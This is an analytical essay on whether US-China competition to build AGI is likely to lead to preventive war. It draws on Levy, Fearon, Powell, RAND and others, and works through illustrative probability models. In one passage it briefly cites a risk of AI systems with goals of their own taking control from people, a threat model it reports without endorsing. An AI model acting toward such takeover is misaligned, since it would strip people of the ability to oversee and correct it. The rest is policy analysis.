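# The case that competition over AGI is unlikely to lead to preventive war

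## What preventive war is and why AGI might cause one

A preventive war is one that a state starts because fighting now looks better than facing a stronger rival later. Historians find this motive in wars going back nearly three thousand years, and political scientists consider it one of the main reasons governments sometimes fight even when they understand how destructive war is. In the 2020s, analysts began applying the idea to the competition between companies in the United States and China to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Some fear that a state about to lose this race would attack its rival before the balance of power shifted. Others think such a war is unlikely, mainly because both countries have nuclear weapons, new technology spreads slowly, leaders would struggle to know when to strike, and they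 have less destructive ways to hold a rival back.

### Prevention, preemption and limited attack

The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), sums up the motive for preventive war as "better now than later". A government sees a rival gaining power, expects its own bargaining position to weaken, and fears both escalating demands and a later war on worse terms. This shift in power matters more than the specific dispute between the two states.

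Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is an example. Russia was completing the trans-Siberian railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur, all of which would increase the force it could use in East Asia. James Fearon recounts in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that Japan's chief of staff put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty, and only if Japan attacked immediately. Prevention was not the only cause, since Japan had also offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, which Russia refused because it was confident of its strength. Levy knows of no war that the preventive motive alone would have caused, and so calls a war preventive only if that motive was its primary cause.

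A preemptive attack is a strike against an enemy believed to be about to attack. The attacker would rather avoid war, but thinks one is coming within days or hours and wants the advantage of striking first. The usual example is Israel's air strike on Egypt in June 1967, launched after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, though historians still disagree about whether an Egyptian attack was imminent. A preemptive war may be lawful, unlike most preventive wars.

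States can also act preventively without going to war. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to keep Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, but did not try to defeat Iraq's army or occupy its territory. Levy calls this a limited preventive strike, and adds that such a strike can still escalate to full war if the target retaliates.

Writers on AI broaden the category further. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), counts missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and coercive threats as possible preventive attacks on a rival's AI development. In this wide sense, a preventive attack is any hostile act meant to stop or slow a rival's rise, and preventive war is its extreme form. Two writers can therefore agree about the likelihood of war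 but give very different estimates for "preventive attack". Terminology also varies, and in the same volume Miles Brundage writes of "preemptive war" when a state attacks to stop another from acquiring dangerous AI. Levy's definitions would class this as preventive war, because the attacker fears what the rival will become rather than an attack already on its way.

### Why AGI might shift power between states

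The RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might stand as far above humans as humans stand above frogs or fieldmice. Mueller, by contrast, includes a capacity for autonomous self-improvement in the definition of AGI. Most of the argument about power depends on that capacity, because a system that could design its own successor might turn a short lead into a long one, while one that merely equalled a good engineer would be valuable but less decisive.

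In this argument, AI systems take over a growing share of AI research, so each generation helps to build the next one faster, and a small initial lead compounds. The leading state then applies its systems to everything else. Mueller lists four things that enthusiasts expect it to gain: offensive military and cyber power that others cannot resist, defences good enough to stop a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. The most extreme outcome is what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible, since its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. But many researchers expect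 fast change. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half saw at least a 50% chance that technological development would be over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people on most tasks.

The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. Levy observes that a rapid shift leaves the declining state less time to arm, find allies or come to terms, so force is more likely to look like the only remedy. Preventive motives have often followed sudden steps in military strength, such as a finished railway, a large arms purchase or a nuclear programme nearing completion. An abrupt jump in capability from AGI would be a similar step. If AGI instead spread gradually through economies and armies, it would look more like ordinary economic growth, which gives a worried government years to respond by other means.

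### The commitment problem

Expecting a rival to grow stronger does not by itself explain a war. Wars destroy wealth and lives, so both governments should prefer a settlement to fighting. To avoid an attack, a rising state could promise to use its future strength with restraint, and the declining state could accept.

Nobody can enforce the promise, because no court has power over states to punish them for breaking agreements. A state that will be stronger later may then have good reason to break its promise. The state that will be weaker foresees this and discounts the promise. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. In Fearon's account, it can cause war even when each side knows the other's strength and intentions perfectly, so better intelligence or franker diplomacy would not remove it.

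If the United States were close to superintelligence and promised never to use it to coerce China, Beijing might still not be satisfied. Patell and Guest give two reasons. First, penalties for breaking the promise that would hurt the United States now, such as a damaged reputation or lost trade, could be trivial once its economy and armed forces had outgrown everyone else's. Second, the officials who make the promise may mean it, but others will hold office later, and overwhelming power may change what any of them want.

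On this account, China would object to American dominance, not to American AGI as such. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a rival would find a trustworthy guarantee of restraint, with a share in the resulting wealth, far more attractive than risking nuclear war. The essay's pessimism rests on an estimate that a country which develops superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Without such an advantage, the commitment problem shrinks, because a state that could still retaliate after losing the race would keep some power to punish a broken promise. Patell and Guest add that a rival which expected to catch up later would not need the promise to last forever.

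### What makes an attack look worthwhile

Burdette and Demelash name four variables that drive the pressure for preventive action. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes them in the newsletter *Import AI 430*.

The first variable is how large, fast and lasting leaders expect the shift in the balance of power to be. The RAND analysis puts the odds of attack highest where leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable benefit from being first. The second is how effective the available preventive options are. An attack on one vital data centre might set a programme back badly, but an attack on one of fifty hardened and scattered sites would not. Levy's point about rebuilding also applies, since a strike that delays a rival by only a few years may not be worth its risks. The third is the downsides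 of those options, including retaliation. The fourth is whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, either as a war or as extortionate demands once the rival is stronger. Israel's leaders felt this pressure after Egypt bought Czech arms in 1955, because they already believed a second round of fighting was bound to come.

A single inequality can hold most of this together. It is a simplification in the spirit of the RAND variables and Levy's similar list, and comes from neither. Let *p* be the chance that the rival gains dominance if left alone, and *L* the loss if it does. Waiting then has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Let *s* be the chance that an attack prevents the rival's dominance, so that attacking removes *s* × *p* × *L* of the expected cost. Against this the attacker must set *C*, the direct and economic cost of attacking, and *r* × *N*, where *r* is the chance that the attack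 leads to nuclear escalation and *N* is the loss from it. Attack pays only if

*s* × *p* × *L* > *C* + *r* × *N*

This example uses invented numbers. A rival's dominance would mean a loss of 100 units, and nuclear war a loss of 200. Leaders see a 30 per cent chance that the rival will gain dominance and a 40 per cent chance that war would prevent it. They expect war to cause a direct loss of 5 units and to carry a 5 per cent chance of nuclear escalation. The expected benefit of war is 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 12 units and the expected loss is 5 + 0.05 × 200 = 15 units, so going to war would leave the state worse off.

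The margin is thin, though. If leaders raised their estimate of *p* from 30 to 40 per cent, the left side would rise to 16 and war would become the better option. The same would happen if they kept *p* at 30 per cent but lowered the nuclear risk from 5 per cent to 3, which would reduce the right side to 11. No government could measure either quantity that finely. Every term represents leaders' beliefs, which Mueller holds matter more for stability than the true pace of AI progress. These beliefs may also differ between governments. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, raises the possibility that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. Leaders who held that view would put *p* low, whatever American laboratories were about to achieve.

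Most arguments about AGI and war are claims about one or two of the terms.

| Term | Meaning | Arguments that bear on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *p* | Chance that the rival gains dominance | Slow diffusion of AI; uncertainty about what AGI is worth; whether nuclear weapons still protect the state that falls behind |
| *L* | Loss if it does | The commitment problem; how hostile the rival seems; how past rising powers used their strength |
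| *s* | Chance that an attack prevents it | Whether leaders would see a clear trigger; the record of strikes on weapons programmes; how quickly a rival can rebuild |
| *C* | Direct and economic cost | Trade and investment ties; conventional retaliation |
| *r*, *N* | Chance of nuclear escalation and the loss from it | Nuclear deterrence |

RAND's fourth variable, the sense that conflict is inevitable, raises *L* because a hostile rival would do more harm if it became dominant. It also lowers *r*, which should count only the nuclear risk that the attack adds, because leaders who already expect a war with the same opponent will see less extra danger in starting one now.

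The inequality leaves out people's attitudes to risk. Levy cites psychological research in which people gamble more readily to avoid losses than to make gains, which would make a declining state more likely to attack. Political incentives often favour waiting, because a leader who starts a war faces the consequences while in office, but the consequences of waiting may fall on a successor.

Even if war passes the test, it may not be the best choice, because leaders have other options. Suppose sabotage has only a 20 per cent chance of preventing the rival's dominance, but its expected losses are just 2 units, 1 from the operation itself and 1 from a nuclear risk of half a per cent. With *p* at 30 per cent, sabotage yields a net gain of 4 units, while war yields a net loss of 3. With *p* at 60 per cent, war passes the test with a net gain of 9 units, but sabotage gains 10. On these numbers,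 war becomes the better option only when leaders think the rival has more than a 65 per cent chance of dominance. Leaders could also build up their own AI programme, arms or alliances, each of which could reduce the danger without an attack.

### How far apart the analysts stand

Writers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict over AI is. Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and Burdette and Demelash, who judge the probability of war low in absolute terms, at the low one. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", an arrangement in which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an AI Frontiers essay defending the proposal, argues that building superintelligence gives states reasons for conflict whether or not anyone adopts the proposal. Rendall and colleagues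 fall between the two extremes. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity, but allow that either might risk war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

Some of the disagreement is about wording. The LessWrong essay calls the risk of war "significant", and a one-in-fifty risk could be significant even though war would be improbable, given what a nuclear exchange would destroy. The rest of the disagreement is substantive, and much of it concerns *p*. Fearon, in a chapter of the 2025 collection, doubts that any lead in AI would let a state safely invade or dominate a country that could still destroy some of that state's cities. Brundage, in the same collection, worries about a government that merely believes its deterrent is about to fail.

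## The case that preventive war is unlikely

Burdette and Demelash assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues, and ask what the political consequences would be. They work through scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war, and judge the probability of war low in absolute terms.

They argue that many states fear decline, but few are in a position where war would be a sensible response, and fewer still would be if AGI spread slowly enough for them to catch up. The main obstacle to an attack by the United States or China is the risk of escalation. In a passage that Clark quotes, they argue that leaders would have to believe they could stop the rival's programme "while avoiding escalation to a general war", which might ruin their country as surely as the rival could.

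Burdette and Mueller, with their RAND colleagues Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, reached a similar conclusion about AI and war in general in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. RAND's summary of the article lists preventive war as one of the six routes to conflict. In the other five, AI might tempt a state that has gained an advantage to use it, allow aggression with fewer losses of life and equipment, cause social upheaval that leaders try to deflect abroad, take military action by accident, or give leaders bad advice in a crisis.

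The article finds it unlikely that any of these would directly trigger a major war, because what restrained states in the past would still restrain them. Leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them. Nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. Institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements reduce the risk further.

These restraints do not all apply equally to preventive war. Hotlines and human oversight protect well against accidents and misunderstandings, but a government may choose preventive war deliberately and with accurate information. In that case, the main restraints are nuclear deterrence and leaders' general reluctance to turn a rivalry into a war. Rendall and colleagues add that an attack might not eliminate the rival's AI programme. Cyberattacks, for example, might not do enough damage.

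### Preserving a monopoly and preventing one

Burdette and Demelash also compare two reasons for starting a war. A state without AGI might attack a rival that was about to become the only country with it, or a state that already had AGI might attack a rival to remain the only one. They find the second more likely. Another version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks in general.

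The RAND finding implies that if the United States reached AGI first and China was close behind, the United States would be the more likely attacker. Patell and Guest, by contrast, focus on adversaries who might attack the United States before it acquires powerful AI.

The four variables in the RAND framework suggest why a monopolist might be more willing to attack. It would know from experience what AGI can do, while a state without AGI would have to guess. It might also have better intelligence, cyber weapons and defences, which would make an attack more likely to succeed and retaliation easier to bear. It would also have more time to act, since it could watch its rival approach AGI over months or years, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act before a threshold that nobody could locate exactly.

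A state with a monopoly on AGI would also have reasons for restraint. Losing the monopoly would return it to rough equality with its rival, which is a smaller loss than falling under the rival's domination. And if AGI had given it overwhelming power, it could get what it wanted by threats. The risk that it would start a preventive war is therefore probably greatest when its military advantage is real but not overwhelming, and it expects to lose that advantage.

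Some American analysts have nevertheless raised the idea of attacking to stop a rival from getting AGI first. In September 2026 the think tank CNAS published a report suggesting that, if China made a surprise breakthrough, the US government should consider military strikes on the data centres behind it. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in its AI incidents monitor, reports that the idea was widely criticised as reckless. The CNAS report weakens the claim that nobody would contemplate attacking a nuclear power over AI. It is weaker evidence of what a president would order, because a think tank doesn't have to answer for the consequences of what it suggests.

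### Six conditions for war

The case that preventive war is unlikely can be made by listing the conditions that would all have to hold for leaders to choose it. This list draws on RAND's requirements and on doubts other writers have raised.

1. Leaders believe that AGI will cause a large and lasting shift in power. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary first-mover gains from advantages that reinforce themselves. A rival that expected only temporary gains could wait for them to pass.
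2. They notice the shift while they can still stop it. IAPS expects China to track American AI development closely, partly because American projects probably lack the security to prevent it. But Chinese leaders could know what a laboratory had built without knowing when its lead would become irreversible.
3. They expect the rival to use its new power against them. Patell and Guest point out that even a government that thought the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage might doubt that Washington would use it to threaten other countries' survival.
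4. They think force would work. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage notes that progress in AI depends on algorithmic insights as well as on hardware. An attacker could destroy a data centre and leave the rival's researchers with everything they had learned.
5. They expect to contain escalation. China and the United States would each have to believe that the other would absorb an attack on a vital national programme without resorting to nuclear weapons.
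6. They see no cheaper option. Espionage, sabotage, export controls and a faster programme of their own would all have to look inadequate.

Any one of these is plausible, but war requires the same leaders to accept all six at the same time.

The condition about escalation is stricter than it should be. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a rival might expect a limited cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear attack to stay limited. If the rival thought such an attack could remove the American lead, it might also prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. Patell and Guest also accept that a government might risk nuclear war to avoid a threat to its country's existence. So leaders need only think they can contain escalation, or fear waiting even more. Fear of a very large loss can also outweigh poor odds on other conditions, which is easy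 to miss when the conditions are listed separately.

An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a government facing a rival close to AGI believes in a large and lasting shift, and a 50 per cent chance each that it notices in time and that it expects hostile use. Suppose also that each of the other three conditions has a 30 per cent chance of holding. Multiplying the six figures gives

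0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0027

or 0.27 per cent, about one chance in 370. None of the separate figures is especially low, and the small result comes from requiring all six.

The same method can illustrate the finding about monopolies. A state that already had AGI might be more likely to believe in the shift (60 per cent), to think force would work (50 per cent) and to accept the risk of escalation (40 per cent). With the other three figures unchanged, the product more than triples, but only to 0.9 per cent.

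### Why the simple product is too low

Multiplying these figures is correct only if the conditions are independent. Otherwise, each figure must be the chance that a condition holds given that the earlier ones do. The conditions are probably linked, because leaders who believe that AGI will transform the balance of power are likely to watch for it more closely, fear a rival's use of it more and find sanctions inadequate.

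Clark thinks much depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI will be enormously powerful, and expects those who are to be more willing to act. A single piece of evidence could also satisfy several conditions. Rendall and colleagues think leaders would be especially likely to risk war if a rival's systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Leaders who saw this would have evidence that the shift in power was large and already under way, and would know that slower remedies might come too late.

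A crisis over Taiwan could have a similar effect. The island produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. In such a crisis, each government would already suspect the other of hostile intentions, and diplomacy might have failed.

Suppose that leaders are alarmed in a quarter of cases and calm in the rest. Alarmed leaders are more likely to meet every condition, but the average probability of each condition is the same as before. For example, if alarmed leaders have a 70 per cent chance of believing in a large shift and calm leaders have a 30 per cent chance, the average is still 40 per cent.

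| Condition | Average | Alarmed leaders | Calm leaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believe in a large and lasting shift | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Notice it in time | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Expect hostile use | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Think force would work | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Expect to contain escalation, or accept the risk | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| See no cheaper option | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| All six, multiplied | 0.27% | 9.7% | 0.04% |

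The overall chance of war is now a quarter of 9.7 per cent plus three quarters of 0.04 per cent, or about 2.4 per cent. That is nine times the simple product, even though the average estimate for each condition has not changed.

Almost all of this risk arises when leaders are alarmed. If they were alarmed half the time instead of a quarter, the total risk would double to about 4.9 per cent. The estimate therefore depends more on the chance that an alarmed government holds power when a rival approaches AGI than on how a typical government would behave.

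With these averages, the total could be at most 30 per cent, if the conditions overlapped as much as possible, because all six cannot hold more often than the least likely one does. Repeated opportunities would also add to the risk. Three separate episodes, each with a 2.4 per cent chance of war, would together carry a chance of about 7 per cent. Dividing an event into many steps also makes it look less likely, because people seldom give a step a 95 per cent chance even when they should.

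Some of the conditions for preventive war are linked in ways that make it less likely. Leaders who notice a shift early have more time to try sabotage, trade restrictions or negotiation. Suppose that the chance of seeing no better option than war is 10 per cent when leaders notice in time and 50 per cent when they do not. The average is still 30 per cent, but leaders must notice in time to start a preventive war, so the 10 per cent figure applies and the combined probability falls by two thirds, to 0.09 per cent. A rival close to dominance might also have stronger defences, so the leaders with most to fear could be the least confident that force would work.

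Preventive war seems improbable under a wide range of assumptions, but multiplying six average figures cannot show that its probability is negligible. The argument is strongest if at least one condition for war would usually fail even when leaders are alarmed, most likely because of nuclear deterrence. If alarmed leaders had a 10 per cent chance of accepting the risk of escalation, instead of 60 per cent, the overall chance of war would fall from 2.4 to about 0.4 per cent.

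### What follows if war is improbable

The claim that preventive war is unlikely does not imply that AGI adds little to the existing risk of war, or that governments need no policy to prevent a preventive war.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that AGI raised the chance of war between the United States and China in a given decade from 5 per cent to 7 per cent. A war caused by AGI would still be improbable, but the risk of war would be two fifths higher. Some of the added risk might come from wars that are not preventive. Levy's definition would exclude a war between the two countries over Taiwan if fear of a rival's AGI was only a secondary motive.

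Burdette and Demelash claim only that war is improbable, and they accept that AGI could create pressure for preventive action. In case progress depends on ever larger computing facilities, they propose building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attacker could not stop a programme by destroying a few sites.

The *Bulletin* article comes closer to claiming that AGI adds little risk, since it predicts that familiar restraints will keep working. But it concludes that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war *directly*, which does not rule out AI worsening a conflict that has other causes. Governments still need to maintain some of the restraints it describes, such as institutions and human oversight, even though RAND's newsletter introduced the article with the advice not to "lose sleep".

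Fearon's chapter in the 2025 collection comes closest to the view that AGI adds little to the danger of war between great powers, because he expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting states that fall behind. But he is mainly concerned with what governments should do. He argues that first-mover dominance is too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or an attack on a rival. A government could still make the mistake of attacking, so his argument is not a prediction that no attack will happen. He also thinks that if AGI weakened states' deterrents, they might race to restore them, and that this race would have its own dangers. He wants governments to give more attention to terrorists who might use AGI to develop weapons of mass destruction and, to a lesser extent, to instability between states.

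Mueller has argued for action in his other work. The abstract of his RAND paper *Heeding the Risks* urges decision-makers to consider seriously how incentives for preventive action could make the transition to AGI dangerous. In a 2026 RAND paper, he and Frelinger proposed a strategy called AGI Rideout. The strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

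Rendall and colleagues think a race for AGI could make war more likely, even if a deliberate preventive attack remained hard to imagine. They expect a race to speed up military AI, leave less time for decisions in a crisis and make the balance of power harder to judge. They want the United States to avoid provoking a race and to work on AI safety, both alone and with other countries.

Patell and Guest's argument for reassuring rivals does not depend on war being likely. They think modest reassurance might be enough to keep a rival from attacking, because the rival would probably be unsure about American capabilities and intentions. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

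Reducing the chance of a nuclear war from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would be worth considerable expense, even though war is already unlikely. It is harder to choose measures that do not increase the danger. Clark points to a dilemma in the RAND findings. Officials who learn how powerful AI might become can prepare for it, but leaders who believe AI will be that powerful are also the most likely to consider an attack.

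## The case that the risk is serious

Some people take the danger of preventive war seriously without expecting one. The main argument for taking it seriously is that a race to AGI could leave a nuclear-armed government facing a permanent loss of sovereignty, and that such a government might accept a much higher risk of war than governments normally do.

### Why a declining state might gamble

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars tend to begin with a dominant state that fears decline. Other scholars who explain war by the distribution of power had blamed dominant states in general, or rising ones. In Copeland's account, a dominant state becomes dangerous when its leaders expect a deep decline and still have the strength to try to prevent it.

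In Copeland's theory, leaders estimate how deep their state's decline will be, and how likely it is if they take no strong action. They also consider whether hard-line policies could reverse it, how much those policies would raise the risk of an unintended major war, and how likely the rival is to attack later if it keeps growing. Copeland assumes they then choose whatever makes their state most secure.

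The six conditions in the previous section describe leaders who deliberately choose to fight, so they do not cover unintended war. A government might instead choose a blockade, an ultimatum or a limited strike, knowing that it could lead to war. It would only have to believe that the added risk was worth taking, not that war was its best option.

*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of how a state concerned above all with survival might compare such risks. In the example, the United States believes it would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it built it. It also believes that if it held back, there would be a 20 per cent chance that China would build superintelligence and either lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States. If American leaders consider all these outcomes equally bad, they will choose to build it.

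The example is about building AI, but the same reasoning could favour an attack. A 10 per cent risk of nuclear destruction would look better than a 20 per cent risk of subjugation if the attack were sure to work. If it had only an even chance of working, the combined risk would be 19 per cent and the attacker would gain almost nothing. The comparison also treats subjugation and nuclear war as equally bad. Leaders who thought nuclear war was three times as bad would not attack even if success were certain.

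Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similarly bleak conclusion about racing. In Tan's model, the prospect of a catastrophe that would ruin everyone does not deter states from deploying AGI, because a state that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. This argument applies only partly to war, because an attacker adds a nuclear risk that it could have avoided by waiting.

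Copeland tests his theory on both world wars and the Cold War, and Levy called his readings of these conflicts "powerful and sometimes provocative". The Cold War is the only one in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and it produced dangerous crises but no war between the superpowers. The theory applies most directly to a leading state that expects to lose its lead, which is consistent with RAND's finding that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. It applies less directly to a Chinese attack to stop an American monopoly, because China would probably be the weaker state.

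### Why the rising state cannot always buy peace

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why a rising state may be unable to offer a declining rival enough to keep the peace. The rising state must offer at least as much as the declining state could secure by fighting now. If it can't hand over that much at once, it has to promise the rest for later, which brings back the commitment problem. Powell shows that the rising state is certain to want to break its promise if the shift in power is large and rapid enough.

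A simple example shows why speed matters. Two states are dividing benefits worth 1 unit a year for ten years, and the winner of a war would take everything. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning now and would lose 1 unit by fighting, win or lose, so it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 units from war.

If a state will have no chance of winning a war next year, its rival will then have no reason to give it anything. The most the state can get from peace is this year's entire benefit, 1 unit. It fights because it expects more than that from war.

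If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 57 per cent next year, it could still expect 0.57 × 9 − 1 = 4.13 units from fighting then. The rising state would have to keep offering at least that much to avoid being attacked. With a generous share of this year's benefit as well, the declining state could get up to 5.13 units from peace, which is more than it could expect from fighting now, so the two states can reach a settlement.

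Powell finds the same mechanism in preemptive attacks, where striking first brings a large advantage, and in disputes over things that affect future power. His examples include Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. A state that gives up such territory is weaker in every later negotiation. Advanced chips could play a similar role in an AI race, because a state that gave up access to them might never recover its position.

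Powell's result shows that full information and a willingness to bargain are not enough to prevent a war over AGI if AI changes the balance of power very quickly, but it does not show that such a war is likely.

### How an AI race could lead to war

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, if both assumptions are right, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival.

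They consider three ways in which the United States might still avoid a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- It might hide its progress. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely to work, because rivals could monitor energy use, supply chains and the activities of researchers.
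- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning to leave the American project alone. That would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

Better security would not solve the problem. If China could steal American research, it could keep up without fighting, but the United States would lose the lead it was racing for. If theft became impossible, China might turn to force. Tight security would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

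Katzke and Futerman assume a decisive advantage without arguing that one is possible, so their reasoning gives no estimate of how likely war is. It is a good reply to anyone who believes both that AGI will be decisive and that rivals will let the United States build it without interfering. It is less persuasive against someone like Fearon, who doubts that AGI would be decisive.

They also cite a war game about racing to advanced AI in which states that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence about real governments because the players were not risking their own cities, but it does suggest that people who think through the losing side's position readily see force as an option.

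Brundage's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is mainly about time. He expects that, unless someone makes a serious effort to prevent it, computers will do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The strategic situation could then change within weeks or months, as it already does among AI companies.

Brundage thinks the Cold War offers less reassurance than people suppose. The superpowers reached a fairly stable relationship only after a long period of developing the idea of mutually assured destruction, investing in diplomacy and military contacts, and agreeing on measures to build confidence. A government that believed its rival was weeks away from neutralising its nuclear forces would not have that time, and might feel it had to strike even with incomplete information. Brundage adds that competition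 over a technology with both civilian and military uses encourages governments to assume the worst about each other's progress and intentions.

The United States and China, however, already understand nuclear deterrence, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Brundage's argument is strongest for dangers that existing arrangements do not cover, such as an attack on data centres or a sudden leap in cyber capability.

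He also warns of a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people can intervene. Neither government would have chosen such a war, so it would not be preventive. But the same automation could turn a limited preventive strike into a much larger conflict, which makes it harder for an attacker to be confident that a strike would stay limited.

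Rendall and colleagues add that governments can count missiles and aircraft, but estimates of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about which was ahead. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. Both might then go to war expecting to win.

According to the same paper, preventive war may not happen, because policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Their disbelief may protect against preventive war while it lasts, but it is not dependable, because further progress in AI would make superintelligence harder to dismiss.

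*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among five catastrophic risks, defined as risks of at least 100 million deaths or comparable harm. Another is that AI systems with goals of their own might take control from people. Technical work on making AI do what its developers intend could reduce the risk of a takeover, but it would not by itself stop a preventive war. An American AGI that obeyed every order might frighten Beijing more than an unreliable one. Discouraging the losing side from attacking would require a political agreement, and a race would leave less time to negotiate it.

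Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of a race to AGI could dominate everyone else. A state might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals, and that lead would be hard to keep if they could steal its models. These doubts weaken the case for war only if the losing government shares them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt dominance partly because they expect rivals to sabotage the leader's programme or even fire missiles at its data centres. If such attacks are what keep the leader from pulling ahead, the doubts give little reassurance about war.

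### Why a low probability still matters

A risk that is small in any one year can become substantial over time. Rendall and colleagues make this point about nuclear deterrence. They say it is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run, even though governments behave as if it will succeed forever.

If the chance of war is *q* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is

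1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose that the United States and China have a serious crisis over AI once every four years on average, and that each crisis has a 2 per cent chance of leading to preventive war. The average risk of war is then 0.5 per cent a year, or about 9.5 per cent over twenty years (1 − 0.995²⁰).

| Annual risk | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
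| 0.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 22.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 39.5% |

If a preventive war killed 100 million people, a risk of 0.5 per cent a year would amount to an average of 500,000 deaths a year. A government could reasonably consider this one of its most serious problems while still believing that preventive war is unlikely, since at that rate it would take about 140 years for war to become more likely than not.

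The calculation assumes that the danger continues at the same level, which may not be true of an AGI race. A preventive attack has to come before the rival's lead is beyond reach. If that leaves only three dangerous years, a risk of 0.5 per cent a year adds up to 1.5 per cent. But the annual risk might be much higher in those years. At 3 per cent a year, the total would be 8.7 per cent, nearly as much as over twenty years at the lower rate.

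The risk of preventive war might also recur. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that catastrophic risks from AI could still arise long after the first AGI. A country that had accepted its rival's first AGI might have to decide again whether to attack when that rival approached superintelligence or a new kind of missile defence. Avoiding war the first time would not remove the later risk, although it might give both governments some experience in managing it.

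### Whether the United States could reassure its rivals

These arguments assume that a state on the verge of dominance cannot credibly promise restraint. Patell and Guest examine how far the United States could overcome that problem. In the strategy they call restraint, the United States would convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage.

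One approach is to use costly signals, which either show a government's intentions or change its incentives. Patell and Guest consider four types.

| Signal | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Breaking the promise brings a penalty, such as public anger or a damaged reputation | The penalty may be small compared with the gains from domination |
| Sunk costs | The state pays a cost now, whatever it does later | An aggressive state would pay it too, to avoid being attacked |
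| Instalment costs | The state pays a cost in future, whatever it does | The same |
| Reducible costs | The state pays now but recovers the money or assets if it keeps its promise | The payment might have to be enormous |

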